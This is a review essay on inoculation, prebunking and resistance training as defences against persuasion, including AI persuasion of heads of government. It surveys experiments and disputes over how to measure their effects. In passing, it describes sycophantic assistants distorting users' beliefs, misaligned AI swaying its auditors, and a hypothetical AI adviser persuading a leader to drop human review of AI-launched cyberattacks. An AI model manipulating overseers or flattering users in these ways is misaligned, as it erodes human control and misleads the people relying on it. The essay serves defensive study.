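# Inoculation, prebunking and resistance training as defences against AI persuasion

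## What are inoculation, prebunking and resistance training, and whom would they protect?

Inoculation, prebunking and resistance training are methods of making people harder to persuade before a persuader reaches them. The first experiments date from 1961, when the psychologist William McGuire applied the logic of vaccination to persuasion. He reasoned that someone who has met a weak attack on a belief, along with its refutation, should resist a strong attack better. Psychologists later tried the idea in health and election campaigns, and in the past decade they have used it mostly against online misinformation. In most of this work, the persuader is a stranger with a single message. It is an open question whether the methods would also work against a chatbot that talks with a head of government every day.

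### Four kinds of method

An inoculation message has two parts, as van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. One part warns that somebody will attack a belief, so that the person recognises the belief could change. Inoculation theorists call this recognition "threat". The other part, refutational preemption, states the coming argument and answers it. Prebunking applies the same procedure to misinformation.

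An online petition claims to have signatures from more than 31,000 American scientists who see no evidence of catastrophic warming. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues inoculated people against the petition before showing them a copy. They first warned that some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree about climate change. They then pointed out that the names on the petition included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science.

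A refutation like this requires somebody to have foreseen the argument, whereas technique-based training teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation wherever it appears. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique. After watching the video on false dilemmas, a viewer should see what is wrong with a headline claiming that a country must either improve its schools or deal with street crime. This inoculation is "passive" because the researchers do the refuting. "Active" versions, often games or quizzes, ask people to produce their own counterarguments.

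Forewarning leaves out the refutation. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled earlier experiments and separated warnings that someone intends to persuade from warnings that give the topic and the position. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a notice to warn people about to discuss politics with a chatbot that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue selectively. They also told some participants which side the chatbot would argue. Such warnings are meant to activate persuasion knowledge, which is what a person believes about persuaders' motives and tactics and about how to cope with them. But warnings can backfire. Wood and Quinn found that on topics that mattered less to people, a warning moved opinions towards the expected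 message before it arrived, presumably because agreeing early felt less gullible than giving in later.

The remaining approach tries to counter the illusion of invulnerability, the belief that persuasion works on others but not on oneself, by showing people that they can be fooled. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes courses in which students experience an AI assistant's failures firsthand, including invented citations and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong). A student who has just enjoyed the flattery has direct evidence that it works on them. Komissarov supports the method only with informal classroom observations and says its use against AI influence has not been tested empirically.

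### How experiments measure resistance

To test resistance, researchers measure a belief, give some participants the protective treatment, expose everyone to the same persuasive message (the "attack") and measure the belief again. The key comparison is between participants who received the treatment and those who did not.

In the climate experiment, 2,167 online participants in six groups estimated, before and after their assigned task, what percentage of scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Estimates barely changed among people who solved a word puzzle instead of reading anything. People who read that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimates by 19.7 points, but when the petition followed, the gain disappeared and estimates ended about half a point below where they began. When a short, general inoculation came between the two messages, 6.5 points of the gain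 remained, compared with 12.7 points for the detailed one about Darwin and the Spice Girls. Final estimates were therefore roughly 13 points higher with the detailed inoculation than with none.

Much of the misinformation research tests whether people can spot manipulation, without attacking any of their beliefs. In the study by Roozenbeek and colleagues, participants watched a video and then rated ten mock social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. The researchers measured the difference between the two sets of ratings, because a viewer who has merely grown suspicious will mark down the neutral posts too. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two kinds of post apart "discrimination", and a general tendency to believe or doubt "response bias". A good score on such a test is evidence that people can recognise manipulative posts, but much weaker evidence that they would hold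 a sound position through a long argument with someone determined to change it.

### Reading the numbers

Researchers report these results in three main units. The simplest is a percentage-point change, which can mean either movement along a 0–100 scale, as in the climate experiment, or a change in the share of people who do something. For example, if 40% of an untrained group and 50% of a trained group reject a false claim, the difference is ten percentage points.

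The standardised effect, written d, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, which allows comparison between studies that used different scales. If the groups don't differ, a random member of the treated group outscores a random member of the other group 50% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, this rises to about 56% at d = 0.2, 64% at d = 0.5 and 71% at d = 0.8. The five videos improved recognition of manipulation techniques by between d = 0.28 and d = 0.68.

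Because d depends on the spread of scores as well as the difference between groups, the choice of comparison group can change it considerably. Van der Linden and colleagues report d = 0.75 for the detailed climate inoculation, compared with people who did the word puzzle. Comparing it with people who saw the petition unprotected is a better test of resistance. That gap in points is slightly larger, but d is only about 0.55 when calculated from the published standard errors. The first figure is inflated because the puzzle group gave nearly the same answer twice, so their scores hardly spread at all.

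An odds ratio compares a yes-or-no outcome in two groups by dividing one group's odds by the other's. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it does not. If the outcome happens in 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the ratio is 1.5. But 3% against 2% also gives a ratio of about 1.5, although the difference is only one percentage point. An odds ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome was to begin with.

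### The person and the persuader

Most participants in these experiments are online volunteers whose conclusions have few consequences. The harder case is someone whose decisions affect many other people, such as a head of government, the chief executive of an AI company, or an official who has to judge whether a new AI system is safe. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that AI systems with misaligned objectives (aims their makers did not intend) could sway the people who audit them.

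Some politicians already take advice from chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a second opinion (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). He would ask what others had done, and whether the government should think the complete opposite. The remark drew a backlash in Sweden (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). In Britain, Peter Kyle used ChatGPT for policy advice as technology secretary, while his successor, Liz Kendall, has said that she uses AI personally but not at work, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Chatbots could therefore influence government decisions through the politicians who consult them, though none of these reports is evidence that one has done so.

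Unlike a false headline that a stranger reads once, an AI adviser can return to the same conclusion the next day with a better argument. It can also be an adaptive persuader, one that changes its arguments in response to the target's replies, history or defences, so teaching the target to resist one tactic may only lead the AI to switch to another. And it may have months of the target's questions, drafts and worries to draw on, which a headline writer does not.

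Trust probably complicates matters more than any of this. Komissarov points out that classical inoculation treats the threat as an outside message, such as propaganda or advertising, whereas an assistant's influence comes from a source the person has chosen to consult. An assistant can manipulate people without anyone intending it, because developers optimise assistants for users' approval and users tend to approve of agreement. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, in which users gave higher ratings to exchanges with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. If so, a leader's satisfaction with an AI adviser is a poor guide to whether it is having this effect.

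The arguments may also be true. The American Psychological Association's statement cites a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook users shared the article more than any other between January and March 2021. There was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had killed the doctor, but the headline was accurate, so a fact-checker would have had nothing to correct. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* raises the same difficulty about an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a complex policy area, because any summary leaves things out and a busy reader cannot easily tell what.

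### AI against expert persuaders

In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published four experiments comparing the persuasiveness of AI systems and skilled humans. They recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, on a 0–100 scale. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

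All 56 elite human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table gives results in points on the attitude scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
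| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

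In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. This is a problem for technique-based training, because someone who has learned to spot scapegoating and false dilemmas may find neither in a long series of factual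 claims. Not all the claims were reliable, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate.

These conversations differ from an attempt to persuade a leader. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that persuasive skill does not give an AI access to a chosen target, because identity checks guard many of the channels it might use. These checks would hinder an outsider, but hardly an assistant the target already consults. The researchers also note that the persuaders and their audience were strangers, so AI may not have the same advantage over human persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts. A prime minister's long-serving aides might do better against AI than the debaters did.

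The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, between about four and ten months after most of the conversations. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. They are unsure whether further conversations would sustain or increase the change, and leave that question to future work. The one long trial so far, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found that two months of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation.

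## How does refuting an argument in advance protect a belief already held?

McGuire began with beliefs that almost nobody disputes, which he called "cultural truisms". American students in 1961, for example, agreed that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and probably few of them had ever heard an argument against it. McGuire thought that people defend their beliefs mainly by avoiding opposing arguments, which is easy with a truism because hardly anyone argues against it. The believer becomes very confident but has no practice in answering a challenge, like someone raised in a germ-free room who has never been exposed to an infection.

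If this is right, giving people more reasons for a truism should do little to protect it, because they already think it is obviously true and have no motive to absorb the reasons. Showing them an objection along with its refutation should work better. The objection threatens the belief, which gives them a motive to prepare a defence, and the refutation gives them an answer and an example of how to argue back.

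### The experiment with health truisms

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire tested this on 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois. He told them he was developing a test of analytical thinking for selecting senior government personnel. They had five minutes to read each message of about 600 words and underline the crucial clause in every paragraph. This task hid the purpose of the study and made them read closely. The messages concerned the truism about toothbrushing and three others, about chest X-rays, penicillin and annual visits to the doctor.

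For the annual visit, a supportive message explained that check-ups catch illness early and reduce epidemics. A refutational message raised and answered two objections, that universal check-ups would swamp medical facilities and that they would interfere with specialisation among doctors. The attack then developed two objections at length, with what looked like factual evidence. Some students were given the objections they had just seen refuted, while others were given two new ones, that check-ups encourage hypochondria and that people with symptoms would put off seeing a doctor until their next appointment.

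At the end, students rated their agreement with each truism on a 15-point scale. Agreement averaged 12.44 for truisms that McGuire had left alone and 9.94 for those he had attacked without any defence. The table shows the averages when a defence came before the attack.

| Defence | After an attack with the refuted arguments | After an attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive message | not applicable | 10.54 |
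| Refutational message | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both messages | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The refutational message prevented nearly all of the damage when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but none of it when the arguments were new. The supportive message alone gave almost no protection, even though it had raised belief to 13.48 among students who faced no attack. People's confidence straight after a briefing is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist a later attack.

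Students who read both the refutation and the supportive message lost less than half as much belief to new arguments as they otherwise would have. McGuire concluded that the refutation made them want reasons for their belief and the supportive message supplied some. They had also read twice as much in favour of the belief, but the extra reading did not help them against the refuted arguments, so the amount of reading alone probably does not explain the result.

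McGuire was surprised that refutation failed to protect against new arguments, because it had done so in two of his earlier experiments. Those experiments left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, whereas here the attack followed at once. He suggested that people who have never defended a truism need time to find reasons for it, so protection should grow for a while before it fades.

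McGuire also gave some students the defence after the attack, and it worked about as well as giving it beforehand. If that holds outside the laboratory, an aide who answers a bad argument the same afternoon a leader hears it could do as much good as one who prepared the leader for it. But the aide would have to know about the argument, and a leader's conversations with a chatbot may be private.

McGuire warned against applying his results to other kinds of attack on a belief. His students had to read an impersonal text, and he thought the outcome might differ if people chose to hear the message, or if it came from friends or from an authority who was present. A leader who consults an AI adviser has chosen to hear it and may regard it as an authority.

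### Sixty years later

McGuire reported too few statistics for anyone to calculate reliable effect sizes. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (*Sixty Years Later*, 2023) therefore repeated his first inoculation experiment, run with Demetrios Papageorgis, on 679 students at Dutch universities. The students read essays about two truisms, the benefits of antibiotics (using McGuire's original text) and the importance of investing in education. Some essays refuted objections and others gave only supporting reasons, while a control group read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read an attack on both beliefs.

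On the 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons and 2.22 in the control group. This supports McGuire's main result, although the results for individual topics were less consistent. On education, inoculation cut the fall from 3.04 points to 1.74. On antibiotics, belief fell by 1.40 points without inoculation and 1.06 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

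The benefit is also smaller than the falls in score suggest. Before the attack, inoculated students scored slightly lower than the control group, at 12.91 against 13.13, perhaps because the objections had unsettled some of them. After it, they scored 11.51 and the control group 10.91, a gap of 0.6 points. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below 10 after the first session. This limited the study to people who held the beliefs firmly, but it would also have removed anyone who stopped holding them because of the inoculation.

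Fransen and colleagues had trouble finding truisms. When they tested McGuire's on 56 students, the average scores ranged from 6.25 to 11.73, all below their minimum of 13. Most of the beliefs that matter to a government are more contested than the benefits of toothbrushing were, so the original theory may not describe them well.

### Is threat what makes it work?

John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). Inoculated people resisted attacks better than people who received no treatment (d = 0.43) and better than people who read supportive messages (d = 0.22). The analysis excludes McGuire's experiments because they lacked the necessary statistics. Only about half the studies included a supportive message for comparison.

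Banas and Rains found that refuting arguments in advance protected people equally well whether or not the later attack used those same arguments. This helps anyone preparing a leader, since nobody can foresee every argument. It also suggests that the refutation does more than supply answers, because answers to one objection would be little use against another. McGuire's explanation was that a threat to a belief motivates people to build a wider defence of it for themselves.

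Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threat or cared more about the issue, though if threat drives inoculation, more threat should increase resistance, at least up to a point.

The problem may lie in how researchers measure threat. The usual questionnaire asks people whether the possibility of changing their mind seems dangerous, risky or scary. This measures fear, but a person can want to defend a belief without being afraid of losing it. Banas and Adam Richards proposed a scale in 2017 that instead asks whether people feel motivated to resist and argue back. Threat may also have varied too little for its effect to show. When Michael Pfau and colleagues wrote more alarming warnings for a 2010 experiment, readers felt no more threatened than after ordinary ones.

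Inoculation may also work partly by other means. *Inoculation Theory and Affect* (Compton, Ivanov and Hester, 2022) reviews several studies that measured threat and counterarguing and estimated how much of the resistance they accounted for. They did not seem to account for all of it. In a 2001 experiment by Pfau's group, angry messages produced more threat than cheerful ones, but the cheerful messages produced the most resistance. Pfau's group had no obvious theoretical explanation for this. Perhaps the cheerful messages reassured people.

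So far, there is decent evidence for McGuire's prediction that refuting arguments in advance helps protect a belief, often even against arguments that weren't refuted. There is much less evidence about why it works, including for his explanation, so it is hard to say when it will fail. The evidence also gives little support to the idea that a briefing should frighten its audience.

### Reading a refutation or producing one

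If practice matters, people should gain more from writing their own refutations than from reading someone else's. McGuire and Papageorgis tested both in their first experiment, and Fransen and colleagues judge from the published averages that the two methods worked equally well. Writing gives more practice, but someone who has never defended a belief may produce a weak answer and remember the objection instead.

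A chatbot could help by acting as a sparring partner. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, tested this with a website called MindFort. They analysed results from 61 adults, most of them in the United States or Britain, who each took four short lessons on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. Each lesson used a different method:

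- In the chatbot lesson, a program based on GPT-4o pretended to believe common misconceptions and pushed the participant to find evidence against them.
- In the writing lesson, participants saw four misconceptions and wrote a refutation of each, using outside sources but no AI.
- In the reading lesson, they read an essay supporting the true belief, with no mention of objections.
- In the control lesson, they did nothing.

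Participants then read a persuasive essay full of misinformation and misused citations. On a 15-point scale, their certainty in the true belief fell by 2.18 points after the control lesson, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after the chatbot.

The chatbot's lead is uncertain. An overall comparison of the four lessons did not reach statistical significance. In direct comparisons, the chatbot did better than doing nothing but did not differ significantly from reading or writing. In a model that allowed for differences between people and between topics, no method differed reliably from doing nothing, and the estimated benefit was smaller for the chatbot (0.32 points) than for reading (0.45).

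Szabó and colleagues also report that the chatbot beat reading and writing once they controlled for how easily each person was persuaded, by comparing each person's result in a lesson with their result in the control lesson. But that adjusts all of a person's results by the same amount, so it cannot change which method worked better for that person. The new finding must come from something else, such as the statistical test or the choice of which extreme scores to exclude. The exclusions seem to matter. Readers gained 0.29 points during the lesson and lost 1.80 after the attack, which should leave them about 1.5 points down, but their reported overall loss is 0.54. On that overall measure, reading did better than the chatbot, whose users lost 1.35.

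MindFort is therefore weak evidence that active refutation works better than passive. Its design may have put the active methods at a disadvantage, because the attack came before the delayed benefit that McGuire proposed could develop. But the attack used the same misconceptions that participants had just refuted, and in McGuire's experiment refutation worked immediately against arguments that had already been refuted.

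Using a chatbot as a sparring partner proved difficult in practice because it had to attack the user's belief and also help the user defend it. One participant complained that it "seemed to change its position". The researchers suggest giving the two jobs to separate chatbots. Practice also reduced participants' certainty, by an average of 0.34 points during the writing lesson, before anyone had read the attack. One participant reported losing a little confidence in their belief.

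### Contested beliefs and commitments

McGuire expected inoculation to work differently on controversial questions. People who hold a disputed view already know that others attack it, so they need no reminder. They might also welcome supporting reasons but avoid objections. In one early test, people read an attack on a controversial belief and then had to defend the belief in a group discussion. *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* reports that they then resisted persuasion better than a control group, but not significantly better than people who had discussed the issue without having to defend anything. The discussion may have helped more than the practice in rebuttal.

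Researchers have since tried inoculation on charged subjects such as abortion, animal testing and the legalisation of marijuana, and Compton and colleagues describe several successes. How well the refutation matches the objection in emotional tone seems to matter. In Robin Nabi's 2003 experiment with videos about animal testing, people resisted best when the refutation was as emotionally vivid as the objection. When one was vivid and the other dry, resistance was weaker or absent. In another study, inoculation preserved people's pride when they watched upsetting television news about the Iraq war, but did not protect their attitudes to the war.

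A commitment is harder to protect than an opinion, because people can break it without changing their minds. Someone who gives up running in February usually still thinks that exercise is healthy. In *Inoculating Resolve*, researchers tried to protect the New Year's resolutions of 137 American students. Because every resolution was different, they wrote one general message of 214 words. It warned that resolutions face challenges, described and answered some of them, and told readers that preparation would help.

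A week or more later, 99 students completed a second survey. On a scale from 0 to 100, inoculated students rated their intention to keep the resolution at 81, and the control group rated theirs at 82. Inoculated students were slightly more confident, at 82 compared with 77 for the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The message had made students more apprehensive about challenges without making them any more motivated to resist. This fits the suspicion that the usual threat questionnaire measures the wrong thing, although one small experiment cannot confirm it.

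The researchers offer several possible explanations for the result. The COVID-19 pandemic began during the study, some students had invented a resolution only because the survey asked for one, and nobody staged an attack, so the study depended on whatever temptations came along. The message may also have been too general. But Compton and colleagues describe a study in which more specific messages also failed to protect students. Compton and Pfau wrote them to help students resist the temptation to plagiarise, with some appealing to fear, some to guilt and some to reason.

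Inoculation has worked better for some other personal difficulties. Students who read a message that raised and refuted common worries about public speaking felt less anxious about it. But the message helped them with something they had to do anyway, which is easier than getting them to keep a promise once they are tempted to break it.

### A refutation for a leader

Suppose that a head of government has decided that no AI system may launch a cyberattack on another state until an official has reviewed the evidence. Months later, an AI adviser points out that the official has approved all 200 of the system's recommendations, so the review seems to add a delay of twenty minutes and nothing else. A briefing that merely repeated the importance of human control would resemble McGuire's supportive message. The leader would agree with every word and still have no answer to the argument. A refutational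 briefing might say:

> You will hear good arguments for dropping this review, and one of them may persuade you. One might be that the official has approved all 200 recommendations, so the review only adds delay. But the official may have missed mistakes. Even if all 200 recommendations were right, the system could still be wrong about once in 70 cases, which is too often when a mistake could start a war. The review is also mainly for cases that may not have come up yet, such as forged evidence that incriminates the wrong country. If twenty minutes is too long, a better fix is to have more officials on duty.

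The first sentence supplies the threat, without much alarm. The figure of one in 70 comes from a standard calculation. If the true error rate were 1.5%, a run of 200 correct recommendations would still happen about 5% of the time. The refutation has to be sound, because an adviser that can search the leader's papers will find any weak step in it.

McGuire's results suggest that the briefing should also give reasons in favour of the review, such as that the leader will have to answer to parliament for any attack and that an attack cannot be recalled. His students resisted new arguments best when they had read both supporting reasons and refutations. An aide could then raise a new objection, ask the leader to answer it, and correct a poor answer so that the leader is not left persuaded by the objection. Ideally, this would happen some days before the subject is likely to come up. If the adviser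 is likely to talk about hospitals losing power while an official reads a file, Nabi's experiment suggests that a dry reply about procedure will not be enough, and the briefing should describe what happens to people in a country attacked by mistake.

The adviser may agree that human review is essential and then explain why tonight is an exception, without ever arguing against the rule. The leader could accept this and still sincerely believe in human review, just as the lapsed runner believes in exercise. A briefing meant to protect a commitment therefore needs to refute the case for an exception as well as the case against the rule. It should also state in advance what would justify a real change of policy, or it may only teach the leader to stop listening. None of these experiments tested such a briefing on anyone who held office, and the failures with resolutions and plagiarism are a reason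 to test one before relying on it.

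## Do prebunking games and videos improve judgement or only raise suspicion?

A briefing like the one about cyberattacks depends on the aide guessing at least some of the arguments to come. Technique-based training needs less foresight because, as Roozenbeek and colleagues argue, different false claims rely on the same methods of persuasion. It also doesn't require anyone to settle the facts first, which is often hard in politics. But people who have had a few tricks explained to them may start to see tricks everywhere. Since 2023, psychologists have argued about whether the best-known games and videos improve people's judgement or only make them more suspicious.

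### Playing the villain

The free browser game *Bad News* is a form of active inoculation in which the player becomes a producer of fake news. More than a million people have played it, and it takes about 15 minutes. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes how it works. Players see posts like those on Twitter, decide how to respond, and try to gain followers and credibility. The game rewards them for manipulating people and steers them back if they behave decently. They earn six badges, one for each technique: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling (provoking outrage).

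In the first evaluation of *Bad News*, which had no comparison group, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of headlines before and after the game, and they rated the fake ones lower afterwards. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added a comparison group that played an unrelated game. The 196 participants rated 18 fake headlines, and those who had played *Bad News* became better at spotting manipulation techniques and more confident in their judgements. But a player who distrusted every headline after the game would also have done well on the fake ones.

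### Ninety seconds on YouTube

The five videos by Roozenbeek and colleagues cover emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and ad hominem attacks, which target a person instead of their argument. Each video warns viewers about a technique, explains what is wrong with it and gives a harmless example. The video on incoherence uses a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers avoided politics so that viewers would not feel their side was under attack.

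In the laboratory studies, viewers also rated how trustworthy each post was and whether they would share it. The videos had less effect on these ratings than on recognition of the technique, so someone can notice a trick and still more or less believe the post. The improvement in telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones ranged from d = 0.10 to 0.32, and in sharing decisions from 0.10 to 0.22.

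In a field test, the researchers ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, some viewers saw a single headline and chose which technique, if any, it contained. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video. Viewers gave about 5% more correct answers, slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. On one headline, about an airline whose kindness to passengers "will make you tear up", the video made no detectable difference.

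All six headlines in the test used a manipulation technique. A test like this cannot show whether viewers also began to see manipulation in innocent headlines, as Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) point out in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*.

A later study, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), tested a 19-second video about fearmongering on young British Instagram users. The video used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In a poll with two possible answers, 60% of viewers recognised the emotional manipulation in another headline, compared with 38% of users who had not seen the video. The gap was much larger than on YouTube and was still there five months later. But the poll again had no innocent headline. The researchers also polled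 only viewers who had watched at least half the video, who may already have been more interested in the subject.

### Telling judgement from suspicion

Suppose someone judges 100 false items and 100 true ones. Before training, they reject 60 of the false items and 20 of the true ones. After training, they reject 75 of the false items. Their judgement has improved only if they haven't also started rejecting many more true items.

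Signal detection theory distinguishes better judgement from greater suspicion. It assumes that each item seems more or less dubious to a person. False items seem more dubious on average, but some true items seem more dubious than some false ones. Discrimination is the distance between the average for true items and the average for false items. The person also has a cut-off, the point at which an item seems dubious enough to reject. Someone who lowers the cut-off rejects more false items and more true ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

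The usual measure of discrimination is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(share of false items called false) − z(share of true items called false)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z is 0.25 for 60% and −0.84 for 20%, so the person starts with a d′ of about 1.1.

| | False items called false | True items called false | d′ | Correct answers |
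|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.1 | 70% |
| After training, more suspicious | 75 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 1.1 | 70.5% |
| After training, better at discriminating | 75 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.5 | 77.5% |

The suspicious person catches 15 more false items and rejects 14 more true ones. This trade-off would be worse in ordinary life, where most of what people read is true. If 50 items in every 1,000 were false, the suspicious person would catch seven or eight more of them and reject 133 more true ones.

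People may already be too suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, pooled 303 results from 40 countries and found that people were generally good at telling true news from false. In 203 of those results, though, they made more mistakes about true news than about false news.

Most prebunking studies ask for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. Roozenbeek and colleagues compared the average ratings of good and bad items. This comparison is meant to rule out mere suspicion, which should lower both averages without changing the gap between them.

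Higham and colleagues show that the gap between people's average ratings of true and false news can change even when their ability to tell the two apart does not. Higham used to mark essays in Canada, where the average was about 70%. In Britain 70% is a first-class mark, so he re-marked his first batch to bring the average down to about 62%, although his opinion of the essays had not changed. People rating headlines can also use a scale differently without judging the headlines differently. In one of the researchers' calculations, two groups were equally good at telling true news from false, but one used the extremes of a seven-point scale more often. Its gap was 2.2 points, compared with 1.0 in the other group.

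Higham and colleagues recommend the "area under the curve", a score that depends much less on how people use the scale. It is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

### The dispute over the games

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used this score to reanalyse earlier experiments on *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and fake headlines were comparable, players became no better at telling them apart and more inclined to call both kinds false.

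*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) reported one of the experiments. Players' ratings of fake news had fallen further than their ratings of true news, which looked like better judgement. On the new measure, their score rose from 0.82 to 0.83, which could easily be due to chance, while their suspicion clearly increased.

The table shows some of the results that Seabrooke and colleagues collected, along with their own. A positive figure in the last column means players became more suspicious.

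| Test of *Bad News* | Participants | Change in discrimination (d) | Change in suspicion (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation, 2019 | about 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues | about 200 | 0.09, not significant | 0.47 |
| Real-world misinformation, first experiment, 2022 | 1,216 | 0.02, not significant | 0.37 |
| Indian universities, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 | about 0, not significant | 0.10, not significant |

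Discrimination improved in two of these tests, but both had weaknesses. In the first evaluation, the true headlines were so well known that players rated them close to the top of the scale before the game. In the Indian study, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the improvement may have come from an easier second set.

Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian study but reversed the order of the two sets of headlines for about half the participants. They found no improvement, even among people who saw the sets in the original order, so an easier second set does not seem to explain the original result either. Their study was too small to detect a slight benefit, and each set contained only two true headlines. Other studies have found small gains, including one of 516 Swedish school students (d = 0.06).

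In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues with more true tweets. All four found that playing the Bad News game reduced belief in false tweets, but reduced belief in true tweets as much or almost as much.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford cites another independent study, in which Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that prominent interventions made people more sceptical in general. However, that study may offer little evidence about inoculation. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), who compare defences against misinformation, cite it as evidence about fact-checks and media-literacy tips, and cite other studies for games and videos.

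The proponents replied with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination and that neither made people more suspicious overall.

Stafford says the reply moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works, but he is concerned that all the data came from the proponents' own research group. If their experiments share a flaw, adding more of them does not help. For example, the misinformation in the experiments might be more obviously manipulative than what people meet in real life, so participants could learn to spot it without getting better at judging real news.

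The reply may have found better discrimination where smaller studies had not because its larger analysis could detect a small benefit. This difference in size does not explain the disagreement about suspicion, because the increases in the table, mostly around d = 0.4, are large enough to show up in fairly small studies. The videos may raise suspicion less than the games do, or the result may depend on which headlines researchers choose.

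Independent reviews have not settled this question. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines 30 experiments on 30,530 people and reports that inoculation made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true from false. But according to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis were inoculated. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at telling true from false, which suggests that some of their mistakes came from a lack of effort. Pfänder and Altay have begun another review, but the 13 experiments they had gathered by June 2025 tested labels, literacy lessons and similar measures, not inoculation games or videos.

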